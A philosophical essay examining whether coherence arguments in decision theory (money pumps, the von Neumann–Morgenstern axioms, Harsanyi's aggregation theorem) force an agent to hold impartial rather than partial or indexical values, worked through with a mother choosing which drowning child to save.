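# Do coherence arguments favor impartial values over agent-relative or indexical ones?

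## Impartial, partial and indexical values, and what coherence means

Coherence arguments are arguments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Each starts from a structural rule on preferences, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and tries to show that an agent who breaks the rule will do worse by its own standards. Defenders intend these arguments to apply whatever the agent wants. Some philosophers have also argued that a consistent agent must care about everyone equally. Others think that a person who favors herself, her family or her species can be just as consistent.

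A mother is standing on a river bank. Her son Tom is drowning near her, and two children she has never met, Sam and Ruth, are drowning near the far bank. She has time to reach only one side, and she saves Tom. If a critic objects that two deaths are worse than one, she can reply that she does not share the critic's values. It is harder to say whether anyone could show from consistency alone, without asking her to adopt a new value, that she is making a mistake.

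Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, came close to saying yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes two principles that he found evident. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than another's. The other is that "as a rational being" he was "bound to aim at good generally". Thomas Nagel, writing in 2023, granted the first principle but questioned the second, suggesting that each of us having our own life to live may itself be basic to human rationality. If Nagel is right, the mother can accept Sidgwick's first principle and still swim to Tom.

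### Partial is not the same as agent-relative

A preference is impartial if it stays the same when the individuals in an outcome swap places, so that it depends only on how well off people are, not who they are. The mother's preference is not impartial. She saves Tom, who is alone on the near side, rather than Sam and Ruth on the far side. If Tom and Sam swapped places, she would swim to the far side and save Tom and Ruth. An impartial rescuer would save the two people on the far side in both cases.

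Her preference is partial because it gives some individuals or kinds more weight than others with the same amount at stake. The extra weight can be small or enormous. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker holds that people should favor a friend or a child even over a stranger who would gain somewhat more. But he thinks it wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when a stranger could have an extra decade.

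An impartial person can still treat people differently. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid, and he chose Fénelon because his writing would benefit thousands. Godwin would have done the same for anyone who could do as much good, and he insisted that he would choose the same way even if the chambermaid were his own mother. He asked, "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints.

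Impartiality is also relative to a group. The philosopher Bernard Gert calls an agent impartial, in a given respect and toward a given group, when the agent's actions don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. A mother of five can be impartial among her children while preferring all five to other people's children. In the dispute about coherence, the relevant group is everyone the outcome affects.

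A separate distinction, which writers often conflate with this one, concerns the form of a value rather than the weights in it. Nagel introduced it in 1970, and Derek Parfit later gave it the names now in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains Nagel's version with a phone call. Suppose I have reason to call a friend because the call will make someone happy. The general principle is that if an act will make someone happy, then any person has reason to promote it. The "if" part doesn't refer to the person who has the reason, so the reason is agent-neutral. Suppose instead that it matters that she is *my* friend. The principle is then that if an act will make a person's friend happy, *that person* has reason to promote it. The "if" part now refers to the person who has the reason, so the reason is agent-relative. In Parfit's version, people who accept an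 agent-neutral theory all have the same aims, while people who accept an agent-relative theory may have different ones.

All four pairings of the two distinctions occur:

| | Agent-neutral | Agent-relative |
|---|---|---|
| **Impartial** | Everyone should promote happiness, no matter whose. | Each agent should do what promises the most total happiness by that agent's own estimate. |
| **Partial** | Everyone should count Tom's welfare ten times. | Each parent should favor his or her own child. |

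A principle that tells each agent to maximize expected happiness can be seen as both impartial and agent-relative. The estimate is the agent's own, so a full statement of the principle has to refer back to her. The encyclopedia entry on reasons makes this point about expected utility and calls the result surprising. The pairing looks odd because two people who accept the principle both want as much happiness as possible. A ban on stealing is another candidate if it is read as telling each person to minimize his own thefts, since it then treats all victims alike but singles out the agent as the thief.

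The combination of partial and agent-neutral matters more. A Martian might hold that humans count for more than other beings. This preference is partial because the Martian's ranking changes if a human in pain and a Martian in comfort swap places. But it is also agent-neutral because it doesn't refer to the Martian who holds it. A human with the same view has exactly the same aims, so the two could work together without conflict.

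"My own species counts for more" is a different value. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange surveys duties that people owe to those close to them, and his list of who might count as close runs from children and friends to members of one's own species. A duty to one's own species is agent-relative, so a human and a Martian who both accepted it would work against each other whenever their species competed. The human-loving Martian's value is not agent-relative, so even a sound objection to agent-relative values would not apply to him, and anyone arguing for impartiality needs to answer him too.

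A rule can also apply to everybody on the same terms and still be agent-relative. An egoist, for example, can say that each person ought to pursue his or her own welfare. Hooker similarly argues that a person can impartially apply a rule that people should benefit their own friends and family first, without bending it for anyone. The mother on the bank can do this by agreeing that Sam's father should swim past Tom to reach Sam.

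### "Tom" and "my son"

The mother might hold that Tom's welfare counts ten times. This is named partiality, a partial preference for a fixed individual or kind that the agent picks out without "I" or "my". The human-loving Martian has one too. Or she might hold that *her son's* welfare counts ten times. This is an indexical preference. Stating it requires a word such as "I", "my", "here" or "now", and its object depends on who holds it and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* explains that indexicals are expressions that stand for different things in different contexts of use.

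In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry showed why a name cannot simply replace an indexical such as "I". He was following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, when he realized that he was that shopper. He stopped and straightened the sack in his cart. Perry points out that the belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which itself contains an indexical.

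The same is true of preferences. Suppose the mother loses her memory on the way to the river. If her preference is about Tom, she knows whom to save once someone points him out, but if it is about her son, she first has to find out who she is.

Suppose Tom's mother and Sam's father each say, "My son's welfare counts ten times as much." Her preference is about Tom and his is about Sam, so on the river bank they want different boys rescued. If both had said, "Tom's welfare counts ten times as much," they would have agreed on what to do.

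Time has the same effect on a single speaker. A man says on Monday, "My comfort today matters most," and puts off an unpleasant job until Tuesday. On Tuesday he says the same words, now meaning Tuesday's comfort, and puts the job off again. He has not changed his mind in any ordinary sense, since he would describe his priorities identically on both days. But on Monday he preferred that the job be done on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he no longer does. A preference with a date in it ("Monday's comfort counts ten times as much") would have stayed the same on both days.

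We cannot tell from a single choice which kind of preference an agent has, because the mother who saves Tom acts the same way on either reading. We have to ask what she would want in other circumstances, for example if she learned that the hospital had switched two babies and that Sam was her son. The difference becomes important once an agent can be unsure who it is or can copy itself, because the copy's "I" refers to the copy.

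### Money pumps and the four axioms

The best-known coherence argument is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. A job candidate compares three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

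The candidate prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary to him. But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C. He then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

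A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid paying in this version. He sees that if he accepts B, he will go on to pay for A, so he stops at C, which he prefers to A. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. In his version, adapted here to the contracts, the dean announces three offers in advance. The candidate may pay $20 at once to settle on A. If he refuses, he may take B. If he refuses that as well, he may take C or keep A for free.

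The candidate reasons backward from the last offer. There he would take C over A, so refusing the second offer means getting C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept the second offer, and refusing the first therefore leads to B. Because he prefers A to B even with $20 less, he pays the $20 at the first offer to keep A. He knew the whole sequence of offers when he paid, and he could have kept A for free by refusing all three.

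The candidate could also deny that his preferences contain a cycle, by saying that "A after turning down better offers" is a different outcome from "A". But if agents could divide up outcomes as finely as they liked, no pattern of choice would count as incoherent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. By that rule, "Tom lives" and "Sam lives" in the river case are the same outcome only if rationality requires the mother to be indifferent between them, which is the point in dispute. An argument that starts by describing both outcomes as "one child lives" has already assumed impartiality.

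Her current preferences contain no cycle. She ranks Tom above two strangers and two strangers above one, so the dean could not exploit her.

Money pumps support a larger theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences over gambles must be like if numbers are to represent them. The usual modern statement has four axioms:

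- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a woman, Kay, who breaks this rule. She does not prefer a six-day beach holiday with her children to a two-month painting course, or the course to the holiday. She is not indifferent either, since a seventh day at the beach would then tip the balance, and it doesn't.
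- *Transitivity.* An agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If the mother puts Tom above two strangers and two strangers above one, she must put Tom above one stranger. The job candidate breaks the rule.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
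- *Continuity.* If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. Most people prefer $20 to $10 and $10 to death, and would still cross a quiet road to collect the larger sum.

An agent who satisfies all four has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher probability-weighted average. In symbols, the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ p<sub>X</sub>(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p<sub>Y</sub>(o)·u(o), where o runs over the possible outcomes, p<sub>X</sub>(o) is the probability of o under option X, and u(o) is the number assigned to o. "Utility" here measures what the agent prefers, which need not be anybody's happiness.

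Gustafsson argues that there are convincing money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence. He finds only something close to a money pump against those who violate continuity. Some philosophers disagree with his conclusions because they think a resolute agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. But even if he is right, the axioms constrain how preferences fit together, and partial preferences can satisfy all four.

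### Values that an agent would keep

An agent can pass these tests today and still choose not to keep its preferences. The man who cares most about today's comfort can rank every option consistently on Monday, and again on Tuesday. But on Monday he would gladly let someone alter his Tuesday self so that it did the unpleasant job without complaint. The trades open to him at a single moment need not reveal this.

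The further test is reflective stability. Values are reflectively stable if an agent that could examine and rewrite them would keep them, judging by those same values. The term comes from work on AI systems that might modify themselves. In *Reflective stability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, when choosing how to rewrite its code or build a successor, it would build only a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would build only other paperclip-makers, because any other successor would make fewer paperclips.

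An agent can be willing to stay the same without being stable. For example, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of expected value would approve a successor that works the same way. But it might equally approve a successor that always seeks the highest expected value, because that successor would clear the threshold too.

The paperclip example shows that stable values need not be good. They need not be unique either. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes cases in which agents with rival properties each want to keep the property they have. If partial and impartial values are related in this way, each agent will keep its original values after reflection.

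There are then three claims to test against the arguments and the evidence:

1. *Coherence requires impartiality.* On this view the mother's preference for Tom must break some rule of consistency or fail to survive her own reflection. One example of a partial agent who is coherent and reflectively stable would refute it.
2. *Coherence favors impartiality without requiring it.* A partial agent can be coherent, but consistency, together with something most agents already accept, such as a little concern for strangers, pushes toward equal weights.
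3. *Coherence is silent on impartiality.* The rules govern how an agent's preferences fit together, and the mother, the Martian and the utilitarian can all obey them.

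## What the expected-utility theorems require, and what they leave open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes that an agent's preferences among gambles over finitely many outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent has a utility function u. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, so a·u + b fits the same preferences for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

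Anyone who ranks gambles by the expected value of a function u satisfies all four axioms, whatever the function is. Since u need not treat people alike, one partial function is enough to show that the axioms do not require impartiality.

### A mother who counts Tom ten times

Suppose the mother's utility is ten times her child's welfare plus the sum of everyone else's. Let a child who lives have a welfare of 1 and a child who drowns a welfare of 0. With everything else equal, her utility in the river case is

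u = 10·Tom + Sam + Ruth.

If only Tom lives, u is 10. If Sam and Ruth live, it is 2, and if only Sam lives, it is 1. Now add some risk, so that she has three options:

| Option | What may happen | Expected survivors | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim to Tom | 30% chance that she reaches him through the current; otherwise all three drown | 0.3 | 3 |
| Swim to the far bank | Sam and Ruth live | 2 | 2 |
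| Throw the only rope | One child catches it: Tom with 10% chance, Sam with 90% | 1 | 1.9 |

She ranks swimming to Tom first, the far bank second and the rope third. An impartial rescuer who wanted as many survivors as possible would put the far bank first, the rope second and Tom last. Her ranking still passes each test:

- *Completeness.* Every gamble gets a number, and of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other.
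- *Transitivity.* Since 3 is more than 2 and 2 is more than 1.9, 3 is more than 1.9. The same holds for any three numbers, so her preferences cannot form a cycle.
- *Independence.* Mix some third gamble, worth z, into each of the first two options, leaving each option a probability of p. The mixtures are worth 3p + (1 − p)z and 2p + (1 − p)z. The first is larger by p, whatever z is.
- *Continuity.* A gamble that gives her the swim to Tom with probability p and the rope otherwise is worth 1.9 + 1.1p. It beats the far bank if p is more than 1/11 and loses to it if p is less.

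The dean from the money pump cannot profit from her either. Suppose she is about to swim to Tom. The dean offers to let her settle on that option for $20, then to swap it for the far bank, then for the rope. Swimming to Tom has an expected utility of 3 for her, the far bank 2, and the rope 1.9, so she would refuse both swaps and would gain nothing by paying the $20. More generally, she accepts a trade only if it raises her expected utility, so no series of trades she accepts can leave her where she started but with less money.

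None of these checks depends on the weight being ten. A mother who gave Tom a weight of one would be impartial, and she would pass. So would a mother who gave him a weight of a thousand, or even a weight of minus one, which would mean she wanted him to drown.

To satisfy the axioms, she must still apply her chosen weight consistently. If she gives Tom a weight of ten, she is indifferent between a 20% chance of saving him and saving Sam and Ruth for certain. By independence, she must then be indifferent between a 10% chance of saving Tom and a 50% chance of saving the other two. If eleven strangers were drowning near the far bank and she could save either them or Tom for certain, she would have to leave Tom. A critic can call her inconsistent if she departs from these tradeoffs, but he can't use the axioms to object to the tradeoffs themselves.

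Suppose a mother's coherent utility function counts Tom ten times as much as Sam. Swapping the two names throughout the function produces another coherent agent, who counts Sam ten times as much as Tom. The axioms apply to both agents in the same way, which is a sort of impartiality between possible agents. To be impartial herself, the mother would have to treat Tom and Sam alike within her own ranking, which the axioms don't require.

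### What counts as an outcome

The mother passes only if the outcomes specify which child lives. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. By that definition, "Tom lives and Sam drowns" is a different outcome from "Sam lives and Tom drowns", and the two can have different utilities.

An observer who recorded only the number of survivors would see the mother pay $20 to switch between two plans that each save one child, and he would conclude that she had paid for something she already had. He would make the same mistake about a customer who paid to replace coffee with tea if he recorded both as "a hot drink".

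If the mother's extra concern is for "my child" rather than for Tom by name, the outcomes must also specify whose child each boy is. The theorem applies either way, because it concerns one agent's ranking at one time. It does not require Sam's father to share her ranking, or the mother to have the same ranking next year.

### Turning moralities into utility functions

Some philosophers have tried to fit whole moral theories into this form. To consequentialize a theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the highest-ranked one always agrees with the theory's verdicts. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe for doing this. Dreier takes the features of an action that are relevant according to the theory and counts them among the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, he counts a broken promise as a bad consequence.

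An agent-relative theory also needs a separate ranking of outcomes for each agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Abe, who could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking one each. If a broken promise is equally bad whoever breaks it, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. Most people think he should keep it. Consequentializers get that verdict by giving Abe a ranking that puts his own broken promise below two by other people, while a bystander's ranking does not. Dreier applies the same idea to parents, saying it is fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to that of yours, and for you to prefer the reverse.

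Douglas Portmore has described a theory that uses the weight of ten directly. One of its two rankings adds up everyone's welfare but counts the agent's own ten times, and the other leaves the agent's out. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both. Suppose I have two painkillers and need both to relieve my pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Taking the pills scores 10 on the first ranking and 0 on the second, while giving them away scores 2 on both. Neither act beats the other on both rankings, so I may do either.

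The mother's utility is 3 for swimming to Tom and 2 for swimming to the far bank, so by her own preferences she should swim to Tom. Portmore's theory permits this partiality but does not require it.

Brown shows that some theories resist this treatment. He counts a theory as consequentialist only if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds that everyone ought to maximize, and he proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

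- *Agent neutrality.* If an option is right for one person, it is right for anyone choosing from the same options.
- *No moral dilemmas.* At least one of the options is always right.
- *Dominance.* If x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is never right when x is available.

Theories that let an act be right by either of two standards can violate the dominance condition. Brown's example is Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism, in which an act is right if it is best either for everyone in total or for everyone except the agent. In the outcome (1, 0), the agent has one unit of welfare and the only other person has none. If the options are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the first two are right and the third is wrong. Without (1, 1), the third becomes right because it ties for the best total. No single ranking gives both verdicts. This is a problem for representing the theory's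 permissions with one ranking, but a person who always chose the best total would obey the theory and have a utility function.

Agent-relative theories break the first condition. If each of us ought to avoid violating rights ourselves, you and I should choose differently between a world in which only I violate a right and a world in which only you do. Brown claims only that such theories are incompatible with there being one thing, the good, that we all ought to maximize. He says he is not calling them incoherent, and he thinks they are better understood as giving each of us a different thing to maximize.

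That is all the expected-utility theorem requires. It gives each coherent agent a utility function, and Tom's mother and Sam's father can have different ones. Brown's result therefore limits what can count as a shared theory of the good, but it does not imply that either parent is incoherent.

Philosophers disagree about which ethical theories can be consequentialized, or restated as rankings of outcomes. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown and Portmore that even a theory with a single agent-neutral value is consistent with agent-centered constraints, which forbid a person to do certain things even to prevent others from doing more of them. He proposes that each agent assess outcomes from the first-person point of view. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues instead that Kantian and Aristotelian ethics cannot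 be consequentialized at all. This dispute does not affect the mother's case, because her preference was already a ranking of outcomes.

Choices between gambles depend on how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as on their order, so a ranking alone doesn't determine a utility function. Brown sets uncertainty aside, but Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is imperfect. This is easy for simple weights such as the mother's but harder for absolute rules.

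### If any behavior can be made coherent

According to the triviality objection, if we may build whatever matters into the outcomes, no one is ever incoherent. The job candidate paid the dean $60 and ended up with the contract he started with, but we can describe every outcome together with the full history of offers that led to it. We can then give a utility of 1 to the history he lived through and 0 to every other. On this description, he got exactly what he wanted most, and the same construction works for any behavior. The objection also threatens the mother's defense, because her coherence counts for nothing if she is coherent only in the sense in which everyone is.

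Philosophers usually credit John Broome with the standard reply, that we may treat two outcomes as different only if the difference between them justifies a preference. Gustafsson's rule, that two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, serves the same purpose. He applies it to a traveler who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. The traveler says there is no cycle, because staying home would make him a coward when the alternative is mountaineering, and so is a different outcome from staying home when the alternative is Rome.

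Gustafsson accepts that a person may care about being a coward, but not about the bare fact that some other option was available. Staying home to avoid the mountains is therefore a different outcome from staying home without cowardice. The traveler also claims to prefer mountaineering to having stayed home when the only alternative was Rome, although nobody could ever offer him that choice. But staying home instead of going to Rome involves no cowardice, so it is the same outcome as staying home without cowardice, which he could be offered as an alternative to mountaineering. His preferences are then cyclic again, and he can be money-pumped.

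The rule requires a judgment about what a rational person may care about, and the four axioms contain no such judgment. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is departing from a purely formal approach to decision theory when he rules out caring about a past plan for its own sake.

In the river case, then, the question is whether rationality requires the mother to be indifferent between saving Tom and saving Sam. If a critic can show that it does, she is already irrational, and he doesn't need a money pump. Otherwise the outcomes remain distinct, and the money pump doesn't work against her. A judgment about partiality, made independently of the coherence argument, therefore settles the matter before that argument starts. A critic might say, as Godwin did, that there is no magic in the pronoun "my", but that is an argument about what justifies a preference, and it has to succeed without help from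 the axioms.

The mother's distinction is also much less suspicious than the candidate's, because she tells outcomes apart by who is alive afterward, while he has to use offers that are no longer open. Some preferences are still incoherent when outcomes are distinguished by who lives. A mother who preferred saving Tom to Sam, Sam to Ruth, and Ruth to Tom would have a cycle, and the dean could still take her money. The triviality objection is a good reason to restrict how finely agents may divide outcomes, but it doesn't show that they should be barred from distinguishing outcomes by which child lives.

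### Partiality that does strain the axioms

Some forms of partiality do break an axiom. How much this matters depends on the argument for that axiom. Gustafsson's pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence share several assumptions. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Another is that preferences are irrational if they would force this in any possible situation, however unlikely. A third, which he calls decision-tree separability, is that only the options still open bear on what it is rational to choose. He also needs the following:

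| Axiom | Further assumptions in Gustafsson's argument |
|---|---|
| Completeness | If a small loss on one side leaves the agent without a preference, so does some small loss on the other. A cautious agent avoids a choice that may leave her worse off and cannot leave her better off. |
| Transitivity | Completeness, plus one of two principles: a small loss always breaks a tie, or a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in some event is preferable. |
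| Independence | Completeness and transitivity. Making one prize in a gamble slightly worse makes the gamble worse. |
| Continuity | The other three axioms. It is irrational to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything in return. |

*Absolute priority for oneself* breaks continuity. An egoist might put any gain to himself, however small, above any gain to others, but still prefer that strangers live when his own interests are not at stake. He prefers a free cup of coffee to the rescue of a thousand strangers, and the rescue to nothing. Continuity requires him to prefer the certain rescue to a gamble between the coffee and nothing if the chance of coffee is small enough. But he prefers the gamble at any chance above zero, even one in a billion.

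Gustafsson argues that such an agent can lose a fixed amount of something he cares about in exchange for almost nothing. Gustafsson grants that this is only "almost" a money pump, since the agent gets a tiny chance of something he values more. In the egoist's case, the loss is strangers' lives, which matter to him only as a tie-breaker.

The egoist can satisfy continuity by giving his own welfare a very large but finite weight, such as a million times a stranger's. He can also satisfy it by ceasing to care about strangers at all, because a utility function equal to his own welfare meets all the axioms. Continuity therefore gives him no reason to move toward equal weights rather than away from them. A saint who put any gain to others above every gain to himself, and used his own interests only to break ties, would also violate continuity.

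*Strict constraints* cause problems when there is risk. Suppose the mother will never do anything that leads to Tom's death, whatever the benefit to others. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the usual way to translate such rules, in which an agent under an absolute ban on lying assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the mother assigns infinite disvalue to causing Tom's death, then any chance of causing it also has infinite disvalue, so driving him to school is as bad as throwing him in the river. Dreier instead gives avoiding violations absolute priority over everything else. This distinguishes the two acts, but the mother must then accept any loss to strangers for the smallest reduction in Tom's risk, and she violates continuity as the egoist does.

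She might adopt a threshold, refusing to impose more than a 5% risk of death on Tom and helping as many strangers as she can below that line. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a problem for rules like this. Suppose she can carry out two rescues, each with an independent 4% chance of killing Tom. Her rule allows each rescue on its own but forbids the pair, because the chance that at least one of them kills him is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%.

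The threshold also breaks independence. Suppose a rescue would save ten strangers for certain but has an 8% chance of killing Tom. She prefers doing nothing. A coin toss between the rescue and doing nothing has only a 4% chance of killing him, so she prefers the toss to doing nothing. Her preference has reversed because both options were mixed with the same third option, doing nothing, and independence rules that out.

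In Gustafsson's pump for independence, she holds the coin toss, and someone offers to make its result binding for $20. If she refuses and the toss selects the rescue, she can cancel the rescue for free. She knows she would cancel, because 8% is over her limit, so if she refuses, nothing will happen however the coin lands. She prefers the binding toss to that, even at $20, so she pays. She could have had the same toss for free by refusing the offer and then not canceling.

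Again, she can repair her preferences without becoming less partial. She can count Tom's life as equal to the lives of a thousand strangers. She will then accept a rescue that saves ten strangers if it has less than a 1% chance of killing him, and refuse if the chance is higher. Her preferences are now coherent, and she gives Tom's life a hundred times as much weight as the mother who counted it as equal to ten strangers' lives.

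*Having no preference* between a loved one's interests and those of strangers violates completeness. Suppose the mother is sure that Tom counts for more than five strangers and less than fifteen, but has no exact figure. She prefers one option to another only if it is better at every weight from five to fifteen. She would save Tom rather than two strangers, and twenty strangers rather than Tom. Between Tom and ten strangers, she has no preference. She is not indifferent either, because adding an eleventh stranger would not make her prefer to save the strangers.

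Gustafsson exploits her with four offers that she knows about in advance. A rescue boat will reach Tom unless she redirects it.

1. She may pay $20 to settle on Tom.
2. If she refuses, she may pay $40 to settle on Tom.
3. If she refuses again, she may send the boat to ten strangers for free.
4. If she refuses that too, she may send it to only nine of them, or let it go to Tom for free.

At the last offer she has no preference, so she might choose the nine strangers. Refusing the third offer could then leave her with nine strangers instead of ten and could not get her anything she prefers to the ten, so, being cautious, she takes the ten. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between Tom at a cost of $40 and the ten strangers, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore mean paying $40 instead of $20 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Tom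 at $20, so she pays the $20, even though the boat was going to Tom anyway.

She can escape by never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. If she has refused to pay $20 for Tom, she won't pay $40, and if she has refused to save ten strangers, she won't settle for saving nine. She can refuse the first offer, knowing she will end up with either Tom for free or the ten strangers. As long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy never makes her act against a preference.

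Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind. If she reaches the last offer, the ten strangers are no longer available, and he sees nothing irrational in her choosing the nine when she does not prefer Tom to them. But she keeps her $20 as long as she follows the policy, so she doesn't have to show that rationality *requires* it.

Even if Gustafsson is right that she must settle on an exact weight, the money pump gives her no reason to choose a weight of one. To keep the preferences she already has, she must choose a weight between five and fifteen. The impartial weight of one would require her to give up her firm preference for saving Tom over two strangers.

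### Are there any coherence theorems?

Elliott Thornley has criticized the wider argument that these pumps are part of. He claims that no theorem shows that any agent who does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own lights than another available strategy. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing this. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists his critique as *There are no coherence theorems*.

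He goes through the theorems that people usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the four axioms to a utility function, but it contains nothing about losing money or choosing badly. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated policies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

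The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on assumptions that someone can reject. Thornley mainly disputes completeness. He replies that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already refused. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concludes that they fail too.

Some of Thornley's critics object to the definition. They use "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent who avoids some kind of self-defeating behavior is consistent in some way, and they point out that such results exist. Others say that the cited theorems are real and relevant, and that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other routes to the same conclusion. The index also lists *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

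The definitional dispute matters little for partiality. Thornley is surely right that the expected-utility theorem alone does not show that agents who violate its axioms will lose out. If money-pump arguments can show this, agents must satisfy all four axioms, and the mother who gives Tom a weight of exactly ten already does. If Thornley is right that they can't, the coherence arguments rule out less, and the mother who puts Tom's weight somewhere between five and fifteen can keep her preferences.

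## Adding concern for others: Harsanyi's theorems and where equal weights come from

The axioms let the mother count Tom ten times, ignore every other child, or even want him to drown, so an argument from coherence to impartiality needs some premise about other people. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proposed the modest premise that an option is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. He combined this with expected utility and reached a conclusion close to utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider his result a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the twentieth century. Most parents would accept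 Harsanyi's premise, which is a problem for them if it leads to equal weights.

### The aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and an evaluator, who ranks gambles over what happens to them. It has three premises:

- The evaluator's ranking satisfies the four axioms.
- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for *that person* also satisfies the axioms.
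- The evaluator respects the Pareto condition. If everyone's prospects are at least as good in one gamble as in another, she ranks it at least as high, and if someone's prospects are also better, she ranks it higher.

The evaluator's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every weight above zero.

The proof for two people is short. Suppose Ann and Bob are in the water, and a harbor master ranks the possible outcomes. Each may drown, come out unharmed, or come out with a lasting injury. We set each person's utility to 0 for drowning and 1 for coming out unharmed. Ann's injury has utility *a* if it is exactly as good for her as a gamble with probability *a* of coming out unharmed and probability 1 − *a* of drowning. Bob's injury has utility *b*, defined in the same way. The harbor master's own utility V is 0 if both drown and 1 if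 both come out unharmed.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, both are injured on heads and both drown on tails. In the other, Ann is injured and Bob drowns on heads, and the reverse happens on tails. Ann has the same prospects in both tosses, and so does Bob. By Pareto, the harbor master is indifferent, so ½V(both injured) + ½·0 = ½V(Ann injured, Bob drowns) + ½V(Ann drowns, Bob injured). Doubling both sides, V(both injured) is the sum of the other two values.
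2. Now let Bob drown whatever happens. Ann's injury is as good for her as the gamble that defines *a*, and the difference doesn't affect Bob. By Pareto, V(Ann injured, Bob drowns) = *a*·w, where w is the value of Ann unharmed and Bob drowned. In the same way, V(Ann drowns, Bob injured) = *b*·v, where v is the value of Bob unharmed and Ann drowned.
3. Substituting, V(both injured) = w*a* + v*b*.

This proof follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who point out that the sum comes from the ordinary rules for adding and multiplying probabilities. The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992.

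### A daughter and nine strangers

The proof does not fix the size of w relative to v. Suppose the harbor master gives her daughter Ann a weight of 10 and each stranger a weight of 1. The harbor master has one boat, which can reach either Ann or nine strangers on a sandbar. Saving Ann is worth 10 and saving the strangers is worth 9, so she sends the boat to Ann.

She is coherent for the same reason as Tom's mother, and she also respects Pareto. If one plan improves somebody's prospects and worsens nobody's, her sum is larger under that plan because every weight is positive. Bob's father can give Bob a weight of 10 and Ann a weight of 1 and also be coherent and respect Pareto. The two parents agree whenever Pareto determines which plan is better, but may disagree when helping one child means losing the other.

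Pareto excludes some attitudes that the axioms allow. Harsanyi's 1955 version required only that the evaluator be indifferent between two options when they are equally good for each person, which left room for zero and negative weights. The stronger Pareto condition excludes a mother who wants Tom to drown, as well as an egoist who doesn't care whether a stranger drowns even when he could rescue the stranger at no loss to himself. But it still allows him to give the stranger's welfare a weight of only one millionth.

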